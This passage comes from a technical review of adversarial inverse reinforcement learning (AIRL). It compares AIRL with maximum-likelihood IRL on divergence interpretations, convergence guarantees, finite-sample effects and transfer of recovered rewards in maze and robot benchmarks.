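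With a limited number of demonstrations, even a cleaner objective than AIRL's can differ from maximum likelihood. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses min-max IRL, which looks for the reward under which the expert does best relative to the best policy for that reward, counting entropy in both cases. Given unlimited data, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood. On a finite set of demonstrations, the equivalence holds under deterministic dynamics but fails under random ones, because chance outcomes average out over the true dynamics but not over the recorded trajectories. If the expert was lucky in the demonstrations, min-max IRL partly attributes the lucky outcomes to what the expert wanted. Luck doesn't affect the likelihood of the expert's actions in this way, since that likelihood depends only on how probable each choice was in the state where the expert made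 it.

### Does AIRL minimise a different divergence?

Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations is the same as minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(expert ‖ model), between the expert's and the model's distributions over trajectories. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, argue that AIRL instead minimises the reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ expert), between distributions over state-action pairs rather than over trajectories.

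The two divergences penalise different mistakes. Take the expert who picks a and b with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The forward KL heavily penalises a policy that almost never does something the expert does, while the reverse KL is about the same for that policy as for one that chooses at random. A learner too simple to copy the expert fully therefore tends, under the forward KL, to cover everything the expert does, along with behaviour in between that the expert never shows. Under the reverse KL, it tends to copy some of the expert's behaviour well and drop the rest.

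The derivation by Ghasemipour and colleagues takes two lines. Let ρ_E(s, a) and ρ_π(s, a) be the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit each pair. The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), so the reward that AIRL gives its policy is

log D − log(1 − D) = log ρ_E(s, a) − log ρ_π(s, a).

The average of this reward over the policy's own behaviour is −KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E). If all episodes have the same length, or end with a fixed probability at each step, the policy's total reward is proportional to that average, so increasing the total reward reduces the reverse KL. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) adopts this reading, describing AIRL as a way to minimise the reverse KL a few lines after describing it as a way to solve maximum entropy IRL.

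*f-IRL* disputes this account as well. Ghasemipour and colleagues assume an ordinary discriminator, it objects, while AIRL uses one with a special form. If AIRL's discriminator did reach the best possible D, then f would depend on the current policy and could no longer be a fixed reward. (The paper's formula for this f lacks a logarithm.) The corrected version is the one given earlier for an unrestricted f:

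f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) ),

where d_E is the expert's counterpart of d_π.

The objection based on the discriminator's special form fails when f is unrestricted, because any D strictly between 0 and 1 can be written in AIRL's form by setting f = log π + log D − log(1 − D). AIRL's discriminator can therefore match an ordinary one exactly, and the derivation of the reverse KL still holds. But *f-IRL* is right that this f is not a fixed reward.

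In the L/R problem, for example, the expert picks L and reaches X with probability 0.731. If the policy picks L half the time, it visits X less often than the expert does, and the best f at X is log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38. If the policy picks L with probability 0.881, it visits X too often, and the best f at X is log(0.731/0.881) = −0.19. The expert's preferences are the same in both cases. The sign of the best f at X indicates whether the current policy should go there more or less often, and its value reaches zero when the policy matches the expert.

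The same example shows that the procedure minimises the reverse KL only if policy updates are small. If the policy starts at 0.5 and fully maximises its objective for the current f, it jumps past the expert to 0.881. If the discriminator is then trained to optimality and the policy fully maximises its new objective, the policy returns to 0.5 and the cycle repeats. The reverse KL falls from 0.120 to 0.067 on the first jump and returns to 0.120 on the second. The derivation describes the slope of the reverse KL at the current policy, but f is out of date once the policy has moved far. Fu and colleagues limited the size of each policy update in their robot experiments, which makes such jumps less likely.

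*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) says the theoretical justification of AIRL is not well understood and offers another one. It argues that AIRL optimises a lower bound from a non-adversarial formulation, so policy updates don't have to be small as long as each improves on the current reward. This cannot be true of every version of AIRL, because in the L/R problem the policy keeps cycling even though each update is the best possible improvement on the current reward.

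The two sides of the dispute have established different things, and neither result supports the claim that AIRL follows the likelihood gradient. Ghasemipour and colleagues show which way the policy moves when f is unrestricted, the discriminator is optimal and the steps are small. Their result does not concern the reward, and they set aside AIRL's reward recovery as not directly relevant to their work. *f-IRL* shows that, under the same conditions, f changes as the policy learns and so is not a fixed reward.

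When f has the structured form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), the discriminator may not be able to reach the best possible D, because this form cannot represent every ratio of visitation frequencies. In that case the reverse KL derivation also no longer holds, and it is unclear what single quantity, if any, the training reduces.

For pure imitation, the direction of the KL divergence may matter little. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, a variant of AIRL that minimises the forward KL between state-action frequencies, and compared the two on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations on Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 8,043, FAIRL 7,924 and behavioural cloning −62. On Walker, the scores were 3,979, 4,297 and 1,804 respectively. Behavioural cloning also minimises a forward KL, but only between action probabilities in the states the expert visited. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that the advantage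 over cloning comes from matching how often the expert visits each state. They caution that properly testing the effect of direction would require experts who do the same task in several distinct ways.

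## Does a correct global optimum make a learning procedure useful?

AIRL does not follow the likelihood gradient, but its global optimum is correct under the conditions of the recovery theorem. A defender of the method could argue that maximum likelihood has no better credentials. Let p be the true distribution of the data and q any other. Then

E_p[ log q ] < E_p[ log p ],

so with unlimited data the truth has the highest likelihood. This inequality only locates the optimum. It does not show that gradient descent on a neural network will get there, and often it doesn't. Yet nobody refuses to train neural networks by maximum likelihood on those grounds, so why should AIRL need a proof of convergence?

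The defence is right that a missing convergence proof is not enough to reject a method. A correct optimum is also worth having, because without one, better training only brings the result closer to a wrong answer. But the case for maximum likelihood depends on more than the location of its optimum.

### A correct optimum is easy to get

Let θ* be the true parameter, and define a loss that is 0 at θ* and 1 everywhere else. Its global optimum is unique and correct, but the loss is useless for learning because a guess that is off in the sixth decimal place has the same loss as a random one, and the gradient is zero at both.

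Computing this loss requires knowing θ*, but IRL has a version that doesn't. This version has a loss of 0 if the soft-optimal policy for a reward exactly matches the expert's choice frequencies, and 1 otherwise. With unlimited data in a finite environment, and a model that contains the expert's reward, it has the same global optima as maximum likelihood. But if the expert goes left 73.1 per cent of the time, a reward that predicts 73.0 per cent and one that predicts 5 per cent both have a loss of 1.

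A loss can have its global minimum at the true parameter θ* and still make gradient descent move away from θ* forever from any other starting point. For example, a loss that is 0 at θ* and 1/(1 + |θ − θ*|) everywhere else does this, because outside θ* it decreases as the distance from θ* grows.

### What else maximum likelihood provides

Likelihood scores every model, not just the best one. Kang splits the expected loss of a policy π_θ into two parts:

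−E[ log π_θ(a | s) ] = E[ KL( π_E(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s) ) ] + E[ H( π_E(· | s) ) ].

The expected loss is the KL divergence from the expert plus the expert's entropy, which does not depend on θ. When the expected loss falls, the divergence therefore falls by the same amount, so a run that stops halfway can still have made progress. A researcher can estimate the loss on demonstrations kept out of training, use it to compare two runs, and stop training when it no longer falls.

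If the reward is identified, the maximum likelihood estimate is also consistent under standard conditions, meaning it converges to the true value as the data grow. Kang credits this result, for the economists' version of IRL, to work John Rust published in 1987. The estimate is also efficient, meaning no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. In the L/R problem, the reward difference between X and Y equals the expert's log-odds of choosing L. After 1,000 episodes, the standard error of the estimated difference is 1/√(1,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), or about 0.07.

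If no reward in the model explains the expert, the estimate converges to the reward that produces behaviour closest to the expert's in KL divergence. AIRL can fail to recover the true reward even when its model contains it. In the earlier two-state problem, where each action works 80 per cent of the time, maximum likelihood with a state-only reward would recover the true reward difference of 1, while AIRL's structured discriminator gives about half that.

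*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives finite-sample guarantees for min-max IRL, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood given unlimited data. When the reward is modeled as a weighted sum of known features, both the excess KL divergence between trajectory distributions and the squared error in the weights fall as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds on the excess risk fell only as 1/√n. The new guarantees hold even if no reward in the model fits the expert.

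Maximum likelihood has failures of its own, and some are severe:

- If the data do not identify the reward, the likelihood is flat in some directions. On the checkerboard, the estimated bonus for white cells would depend on where the optimiser started.
- The estimate can be infinite. If an expert who picks L with probability 0.731 happens to pick it in all ten recorded episodes, which occurs about 4 per cent of the time, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward difference grows.
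- The optimiser can get stuck. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, under random dynamics, maximum likelihood IRL is generally non-convex even with linear rewards, whereas min-max IRL stays convex.

A learning procedure can be useful even without a correct global optimum, as maximum-likelihood fitting of a Gaussian mixture shows. Suppose each data point comes with equal probability from a standard normal distribution or from a second normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. If we centre the second distribution on one data point and shrink its standard deviation towards zero, the density at that point grows without limit, while the standard normal keeps the density at every other point above a fixed positive level. Each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation eventually adds about 2.3 to the log-likelihood, so the likelihood has no global maximum. People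 still fit such mixtures successfully because, with enough data, the likelihood has a local maximum near the true parameters.

### How AIRL compares

AIRL has no single loss that falls as training improves. The discriminator's loss tends to rise towards that of random guessing as the policy gets closer to the expert, but it can also be near that level because the discriminator is too weak to detect a real difference between them. The policy's average reward is no better a guide, since the discriminator keeps changing the reward.

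If the discriminator is unrestricted and optimal at every step, progress can be measured by the reverse KL divergence between the policy's state-action frequencies and the expert's. This divergence depends only on the policy, so when two learned rewards go with the same policy, it cannot show which reward is better.

The policy is a probability model, so one can measure the likelihood of held-out demonstrations under it. To check the reward in the same way, one would have to train a new policy on it from scratch and measure the likelihood of the demonstrations under that policy. This is a sensible test, but each check requires a complete reinforcement learning run, which AIRL was designed to avoid.

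Interpreting f before the global optimum is a separate difficulty, because f then depends on the current policy. *f-IRL* groups AIRL with methods whose reward cannot train a new policy from scratch even after convergence, but its comparison table lists AIRL among the methods whose recovered reward can. The table is correct at the exact global optimum, because f is then the soft advantage and reproduces the expert's policy.

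Near the optimum, f may still be usable. If the discriminator is optimal and unrestricted, the error in f is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visiting frequency to the policy's. If these frequencies agree to within 10 per cent in every state, the error is at most about 0.1. In a state that the policy visits a thousand times less often than the expert, the error is 6.9.

In one respect AIRL does nearly as well as maximum likelihood. With a single state, the best discriminator for n expert choices and n policy choices has

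f(a) = log π(a) + log( expert's share of a ) − log( policy's share of a ),

where the shares are the observed ones. If the policy matches the expert, each share contributes the same sampling error, so the variance of the estimated log-odds is twice that of maximum likelihood. The standard error for 1,000 choices is 0.10 instead of 0.07. The excess shrinks as the policy supplies more samples, which are cheap. Statisticians know this technique as noise-contrastive estimation, and with one state it works for any fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability. With many states, AIRL loses this property because its discriminator has no term for the visiting frequencies.

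### When a finite sample changes the optimum

The result that f equals log π_E at the global optimum assumes that the discriminator is trained on the true distributions. With finite data in a continuous space, the optimal f can be very different from log π_E.

Suppose an action is a real number, the expert draws it from a normal distribution, and the data contain 100 such draws. If the policy already has exactly the expert's distribution, the discriminator can in theory only guess. But the policy's samples will almost certainly never match any of the recorded actions, so a flexible enough f can be very high at those 100 actions and very low everywhere else. D is then close to 1 on the expert's data and close to 0 on the policy's samples, and the discriminator's loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. Drawing more policy samples doesn't help, because f can always have narrower spikes at the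 recorded actions.

The best f on this sample marks which actions the recording happens to contain. If the policy trains on that f, it shifts from a correct distribution toward the spikes at those actions. Maximum likelihood can overfit in much the same way, as the Gaussian mixture shows. Restricting the model and holding out some demonstrations from training is the remedy in both cases.

Even in a small finite problem, chance variation in the demonstrations can distort f. Suppose each episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and seven of ten demonstrations happen to start in the first. The discriminator fits best when f is log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 too high for every action in the first state and 0.51 too low for every action in the second. The learned policy is unaffected because the error is the same for every action in a state, but f is no longer the soft advantage. The likelihood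 of the expert's actions avoids this problem because it is conditional on the starting states.

Practical adversarial methods usually penalise large rewards to limit overfitting. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analyse a method that penalises the squared reward and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. With fixed penalties, the gap from equilibrium in the penalised objective is of order 1/K + 1/N after K episodes of practice with N demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for similarly general models implied rates of 1/√K and 1/√N, although they measured the performance gap without penalties.

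The faster rate leads to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which is not the expert's reward. To see the difference, take one state where the expert picks L with probability 0.731, so that the true reward difference is 1. Use a uniform reference policy, which turns the policy penalty into the usual entropy bonus, and weight the expert's and policy's squared rewards equally. Solving for the equilibrium gives:

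| Weight on the reward penalty | Reward difference at equilibrium | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0.731 |

A lighter penalty brings the answer closer to the truth but gives less protection against overfitting.

### Does adversarial training reach its optimum?

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, describe a simple GAN that can fail to converge. In their Dirac-GAN, every real data point is at 0, the generator puts every generated point at θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generated points match the data. If both models follow their gradients in infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the parameters circle the equilibrium forever. With finite simultaneous steps, they spiral outwards. With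 a step size of 0.1, parameters that start 0.1 from the equilibrium are about 0.35 away after 1,000 steps. Penalising the discriminator's slope makes them spiral inwards.

AIRL's discriminator contains the policy, which changes the picture. In the earlier one-state example, where the policy was the softmax of f, small steps took f to log π_E. The same happens with any policy that keeps trying every action, because the discriminator's gradient for action a is

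π(a) ( π_E(a) − exp f(a) ) / ( exp f(a) + π(a) ).

Its sign is that of π_E(a) − exp f(a), whatever the policy does, so with small enough steps no circling is possible.

With more states, the policy affects the target for f through its visiting frequencies. In the L/R problem, the previous section found an endless cycle when both models fully optimise in turn. Small gradient steps behave better. Let x and y be small errors in f at X and Y, let u be the error in the policy's log-odds, and write p = 0.731 for the expert's probability of L. Once f is correct at S, which happens independently, the errors change at the rates

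x: −(p/2)( x + (1 − p)u )

y: −((1 − p)/2)( y − pu )

u: k( x − y − u ),

where k is the relative speed of the policy updates. The quantity (x² + y²)/(p(1 − p)) + u²/(2k) then falls at the rate x²/(1 − p) + y²/p + u², so all three errors shrink to zero. Near the optimum, this version of AIRL converges at any ratio of the two speeds. (The calculation is original and covers only this problem, with exact gradients and an unrestricted f.)

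The L/R problem is favourable because the expert and the policy both visit every state. In the Dirac-GAN, the real and generated points don't overlap until training is complete. A robot task with continuous joint angles and a nearly deterministic expert is more like the Dirac-GAN.

For GAIL, there are general convergence proofs. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, study the problem

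min over policies, max over α: V(π_E, r_α) − V(π, r_α) − ψ(α),

where V is the expected discounted reward, α are the reward's parameters and ψ is now a penalty on them. They assume that the objective is strongly concave in α, meaning that it curves downwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. They also assume that the reward is smooth and that every policy forgets its starting state at a geometric rate. Their algorithms nearly solve for the best α before each policy step.

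Guan and colleagues prove that the policy then reaches the global optimum, even though the problem is non-convex in the policy. One of their four algorithms gets only near the optimum, because its policy model is approximate. The number of samples needed to reach accuracy ε scales between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴, depending on the algorithm, so making ε ten times smaller requires 100 to 10,000 times as many samples.

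This guarantee does not extend to the reward. When π equals π_E, the first two terms cancel and the objective is −ψ(α), so the best α is whichever minimises the penalty. If the penalty favours small rewards, the final reward is zero. The concavity that makes the policy converge also removes the information about what the expert wanted.

The theorem does not cover AIRL either, because AIRL's policy and discriminator do not maximise and minimise the same objective, and the policy's probabilities appear inside the discriminator. There appears to be no published proof that AIRL's own loop converges in general. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (October 2026) still listed unstable learning as a problem of the GAN framework that AIRL uses.

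Adversarial training can have statistical guarantees like those of maximum likelihood. Rawat and Rust cite Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2023), who provide such guarantees in economics. In that work, the parameters of interest belong to the generator, an economic model that simulates people's choices. The estimator is as efficient as maximum likelihood if the model is correct and the discriminator is rich enough. Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot discard the discriminator after estimation, but AIRL's reward is inside the discriminator, so these results do not apply to it.

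### Maximum likelihood IRL without the inner loop

For a long time the main argument against maximum likelihood was the amount of computation in its inner loop, which solves the soft Bellman equations again for every trial reward. Kang points out that in Rust's algorithm this work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Six joint angles, each divided into 100 steps, give 10^12 states.

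Zeng (2025), in *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, a doctoral thesis that builds on work he and his colleagues published in 2022, removes the inner loop. The algorithm alternates between two cheap updates:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward, and make the new policy proportional to exp Q. This is one step towards the soft-optimal policy, not a full solution.
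2. Sample one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy. Change the reward parameters by a small multiple of the difference between the two discounted sums of the reward's gradient.

The loop resembles AIRL's but has no classifier. The second update approximates the likelihood gradient directly, and the approximation is good if the policy is nearly optimal for the current reward. Each policy step reduces the remaining error to at most γ times its previous value, so the policy can stay nearly optimal if the reward changes slowly.

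Zeng proves that, with a reward step size proportional to 1/√K, two quantities are of order 1/√K when averaged over K rounds: the largest difference between the log-probabilities of the current and soft-optimal policies, and the squared gradient of the likelihood. The proof assumes exact soft Q-values, smooth rewards and the same forgetting condition as Guan and colleagues. For a neural-network reward, a zero gradient may indicate only a local optimum. For a linear reward, Zeng shows that the problem is concave, so the algorithm finds the global optimum.

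Zeng's concavity result takes expectations over the expert's true behaviour, so it is compatible with the finding that maximum likelihood IRL can be non-convex with linear rewards. On a finite set of demonstrations, the second update follows the gradient of min-max IRL, which stays convex but differs from maximum likelihood when the dynamics are random.

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that proposed the rank condition) extends the theory to rewards represented by two-layer neural networks. It drops the assumption of exact Q-values and shows that the problem becomes approximately concave as the network gets wider. Over K rounds, the squared gradient falls only as K^(−1/8), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. The paper also notes that the practical version of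 Zeng's algorithm, which replaces exact Q-values with a few steps of a standard reinforcement learning method, has no convergence guarantee.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues say that their algorithm recovers the true reward, but their finite-data result bounds only the gap in likelihood. The number of demonstrations the result requires is also suspicious, because it falls with the square of the network's width, so a wide enough network would need less than one. The proof assumes that the range of the quantity it averages shrinks as the network widens. This makes the bound easy to meet, but it doesn't show how much data is needed in practice.

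These algorithms imitate experts well. Zeng reports that, with a single expert trajectory on a simulated walking robot, maximum likelihood IRL with a state-action reward scored 4,505 and GAIL scored 1,113, compared with 5,344 for the expert.

| Analysis | What converges | Main restriction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | GAIL's policy | Objective strongly concave in the reward parameters | Samples proportional to 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴ |
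| Zhou and colleagues | Gap in a penalised imitation game | Fixed penalties on reward and policy | 1/K + 1/N |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Trajectory distribution, and reward weights where the data are informative | Linear rewards | 1/n |
| Zeng | Policy for the current reward, and likelihood gradient | Exact soft Q-values | K^(−1/2) |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | The same, with a near-global optimum for wide networks | Very wide two-layer networks | K^(−1/8) |

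### A nearly perfect policy with the wrong reward

Even when the reward is identified, the policy or the likelihood can converge while the recovered reward is still far from the true one. The gap can be large on the wrap-around checkerboard. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can stay put in one black cell. That cell links the two colours, so a state-only reward is identified up to a constant. Let the true reward be −0.22 in that cell and zero everywhere else. This penalty offsets the extra entropy from the fifth action, so the expert chooses evenly among its actions in every cell.

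Adding 0.9 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 1 from every black cell, except the special one, which loses 0.87, gives a wrong reward. By the soft Bellman equations, its policy is identical to the expert's in 63 of the 64 cells. In the special cell, the agent stays put 9 per cent of the time, while the expert does so 20 per cent of the time. The expert spends about 2 per cent of its time there, so the average KL divergence between the two policies is 0.001 per step. A record of 1,000 steps would typically be less than three times as likely under the true reward as under the wrong one.

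But the wrong reward overvalues nearly every white cell by 1.9 relative to nearly every black one. If agents could stay in any cell, an agent trained on this reward would linger on white cells, much like the agent in the earlier checkerboard example.

This problem affects maximum likelihood as much as AIRL, because the demonstrations contain so little evidence about the difference between the colours. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accounts for it by weighting errors in the reward according to the curvature of the loss, so an error that barely changes the expert's predicted behaviour counts for very little, however much it would matter in another environment. With maximum likelihood, a researcher can at least measure that curvature and see which parts of the reward the data leave uncertain. Away from the global optimum, the curvature of AIRL's discriminator loss describes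 how well the data determine f for the current policy, not how well they determine the expert's reward.

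## Do the recovered rewards work in new environments?

The most direct test of a recovered reward is to train a new agent on it in a changed environment and score that agent by the true reward. Researchers can do this in simulation, where they write the true reward themselves, train an expert on it and show the learner only the expert's behaviour.

### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues began with their random 16-state problems, in which the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. Under new dynamics, an agent trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while the action-dependent reward was nearly useless. They solved for each policy exactly, so poor training of the new agents can't explain the difference.

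Two larger tests involved continuous movement. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a two-dimensional maze. It had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the second, the expert was a four-legged robot, the "ant", that ran forwards. For the new environment, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

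| What carries over to the new environment | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, action-dependent | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory-level reward, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-level reward, action-dependent | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the disabled ant, it was the only learned reward that got the robot to move forwards. The robot found a new gait, turning to face the right way and crawling on its hind legs. It still scored less than half as much as the robot trained on the true reward. Either the learned reward was partly wrong or it was harder to optimise, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

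The comparison between the two AIRL rows is the most informative, because the methods differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action. The other comparisons are weaker. GAIL's policy was not retrained for the new body, while every reward-based method trained a new policy there. The trajectory-level method had already failed to imitate the ant in the original environment, so its low scores are little evidence about transfer.

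AIRL and GAIL did about equally well at plain imitation, with 50 demonstrations and five runs per task. AIRL scored −204.7 on a pendulum task and 139.1 on a swimming robot task, while GAIL scored −226.0 and 140.2. Restricting AIRL to a state-only reward lowered its scores slightly on these tasks, to −221.5 and 136.4. As described earlier, the restriction lowered its Half-Cheetah score much more, but the restricted version still did far better there than a random policy, which scores −988.

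### A comparison in which AIRL failed

Three years later, *f-IRL* reported very different results for imitation. Its experts were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience from earlier policies and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The table gives each learner's return as a share of the expert's. The ranges cover tests with 1, 4 and 16 expert trajectories, each averaged over three runs, with negative values set to zero.

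| Task | AIRL | Maximum entropy IRL | *f-IRL*, forward KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.01 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Walker | 0.00 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.90 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.19 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Ant | 0.00 | 0.54–0.81 | 0.82–0.84 |

On Half-Cheetah, *f-IRL* also trained a new policy from scratch on each learned reward, in the original environment. The policy trained on maximum entropy IRL's reward earned 0.96 of the expert's return. The one trained on AIRL's reward earned −0.03, although the policy learned alongside that reward had reached 0.19. AIRL's reward therefore failed even the loosest standard, which is to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the original environment.

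Other groups got AIRL to work on the same robots, so these near-zero scores can't be a general property of the method. In Zhan and colleagues' noise-free tests, AIRL reached 80 per cent of the expert's score on Walker and slightly exceeded the expert's score on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues combined AIRL with SAC, as *f-IRL* did, and report near-expert performance on Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and the swimming robot over five runs.

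Several differences in set-up could account for the gap:

- **Amount of data.** Zhang and colleagues stored a million steps of expert behaviour for these tests. Sixteen trajectories of 1,000 steps, the usual maximum for these robots, contain only 16,000.
- **Form of the reward.** *f-IRL* restricted all the methods it compared to state-only rewards, which had already hurt AIRL on Half-Cheetah in 2017.
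- **Training schedule.** Zhang and colleagues updated the policy several times after each discriminator update, to keep the discriminator from overfitting. *f-IRL* alternated single updates.
- **Tuning.** *f-IRL* replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser with SAC and reports "tremendous tuning". On Hopper and Walker, the tuning ended at a policy learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate for the other two robots.

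*f-IRL* also includes a transfer test on the disabled ant, where its own method scored 141.1, maximum entropy IRL 145.5 and AIRL 130.3. According to an appendix, the AIRL score comes from Fu and colleagues, and *f-IRL*'s own run of AIRL could not match it. The GAIL score in the same table, −29.9, also comes from Fu and colleagues, but it is GAIL's score in the maze, and the ant score is −58.8. The true-reward score of 315.5 is also identical to the one from 2017.

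So the agreement at 130.3 is not evidence that AIRL's transfer result is reproducible. The table also doesn't show that *f-IRL* transfers better, since an 11-point gap between experiments with different optimisers and demonstrations could easily be noise. A second table reports a score of 232.5 for *f-IRL*, but that is its best run, with up to 50 demonstrations, compared with the same copied averages. The first table does suggest that maximum likelihood, in the form of maximum entropy IRL, can transfer at least as well as AIRL did in its published result.

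### When episodes can end early

In *f-IRL*'s comparison, AIRL did worst on the hopper, walker and ant, the three robots whose episodes can end early. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode stops when the hopper or walker falls over, or when the ant's body leaves a permitted range of heights. Half-Cheetah episodes always run to the time limit.

The usual rewards for adversarial imitation have a bias in such tasks. An agent receives nothing after an episode ends, so ending it is attractive when the remaining rewards would be negative and unattractive when they would be positive. With AIRL's labelling, where D is high on expert data, the sign depends on the formula:

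| Reward for the policy | Sign | Effect when an episode can end early |
|---|---|---|
| log D | Always negative | Encourages ending it |
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | Encourages prolonging it |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | Either, but negative on average until the policy matches the expert | Tends to encourage ending it during training |

The last row follows from the earlier result that, with the best possible discriminator, the policy's average reward in AIRL is the negative of a KL divergence. A clumsy walker that averages a reward of −0.5 per step totals −500 over 1,000 steps but only −5 if it falls after ten. Because the expert never falls, the discriminator can discourage falling, but only by giving very low rewards to the few steps before a fall.

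The raw scores fit this explanation. AIRL's walker scored about 9, while the expert scored more than 5,000. The task pays 1 per step for staying upright, so the robot probably fell almost at once. But the bias can't be the only cause. *f-IRL* also tested a variant of AIRL with an ordinary discriminator. That variant reached 0.91 to 0.94 of the expert's return on Hopper, even though its reward has the same negative average.

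According to Zhang and colleagues, Kostrikov and colleagues (2019) designed the discriminator-actor-critic algorithm partly to address this kind of bias. One remedy is to have the discriminator score the end state too, so that ending an episode no longer gives zero reward by default.

The same bias can distort transfer scores. When a task rewards the agent for staying upright, a recovered reward that is too high everywhere could score well because the agent avoids falling, even if the recovered reward contains little else about what the expert wanted.

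### PPO or SAC?

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger set of transfer tests. In three, they moved a reward between mazes with different walls. In another, they moved it from the ant to the disabled ant, and in the last, to an ant with legs twice as long. They compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour and limits the size of each update. Either algorithm could be used within AIRL to learn the reward, and either could be used afterwards to train the new agent.

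Learning the reward with PPO and training the new agent with SAC worked best. Over five runs, this combination performed nearly as well as an agent trained with SAC on the true reward in all five tests. Using SAC inside AIRL gave poor transfer, whichever algorithm trained the new agent. The paper shows these results only as learning curves. Rewards saved at six points late in training all worked, so the good results did not depend on a lucky choice of stopping point.

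This is better evidence that AIRL's rewards transfer than the copied figure in *f-IRL*. The result is puzzling, though, because AIRL imitated the expert faster and better with SAC than with PPO but learned a worse reward with SAC.

Zhang and colleagues blame SAC's entropy bonus. They assume an expert that maximises ordinary reward and a learner that is soft-optimal, and derive that the recovered reward contains an extra term,

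γα E[ log π(a′ | s′) ],

where α is the weight on the entropy bonus and π is the expert's policy. This term depends on the old dynamics, so it would make the reward unreliable in a new environment. They contrast this with the recovery proof by Fu and colleagues, which they describe as using the ordinary Bellman equation.

That description is wrong. The proof by Fu and colleagues uses soft values, with a soft maximum over the next state's actions. When the expert and the learner are both soft-optimal at the same temperature, the entropy terms appear on both sides and cancel. The extra term comes entirely from assuming that the expert and the learner are different kinds of agent.

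Even under that assumption, the argument has a gap. In a finite problem, an expert that maximises ordinary reward and has a single best action takes it with probability 1. The logarithm of that probability is 0, so the extra term vanishes. A soft-optimal learner also could not match such an expert exactly, because it gives every action a positive probability.

PPO does not remove entropy from AIRL either, because the −log π term in AIRL's reward is already an entropy bonus. SAC adds its own bonus on top, so as Zhang and colleagues describe their method, it counts entropy twice. This is a real problem, and we can calculate its effect in the L/R problem, where the true reward difference between X and Y is 1. The calculation assumes an unrestricted, optimal discriminator:

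| Weight on SAC's additional bonus | Learned policy's probability of L | Recovered reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.713 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.661 | 1.33 |

The policy is too random, so it visits X less often than the expert does, and the discriminator raises the reward there. The recovered reward is wrong, but it still favours X. Using only f as SAC's reward would remove the double counting. In this small problem the error is mostly in the reward's scale, so it doesn't explain why transfer would fail almost completely.

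*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports the same five tests but attributes the results to noise. SAC learns from actions that older policies chose. An algorithm can correct for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. For example, if the old policy chose L half the time and the current one chooses it 80 per cent of the time, the weights are 1.6 for L and 0.4 for R. The weights average 1 but vary, and the follow-up argues that this variation makes reward learning unstable and assumes that PPO has none.

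The calculation is correct for algorithms that use these weights, but standard SAC does not use them. It draws the next action from the current policy, so it doesn't need them. Noise should also harm imitation, but SAC did better than PPO there.

An algorithm that reuses old data but has no entropy bonus could help separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, inside AIRL. Its imitation scores varied widely over ten runs in a maze, which they attribute to vanishing gradients, so the experiment could not separate the explanations.

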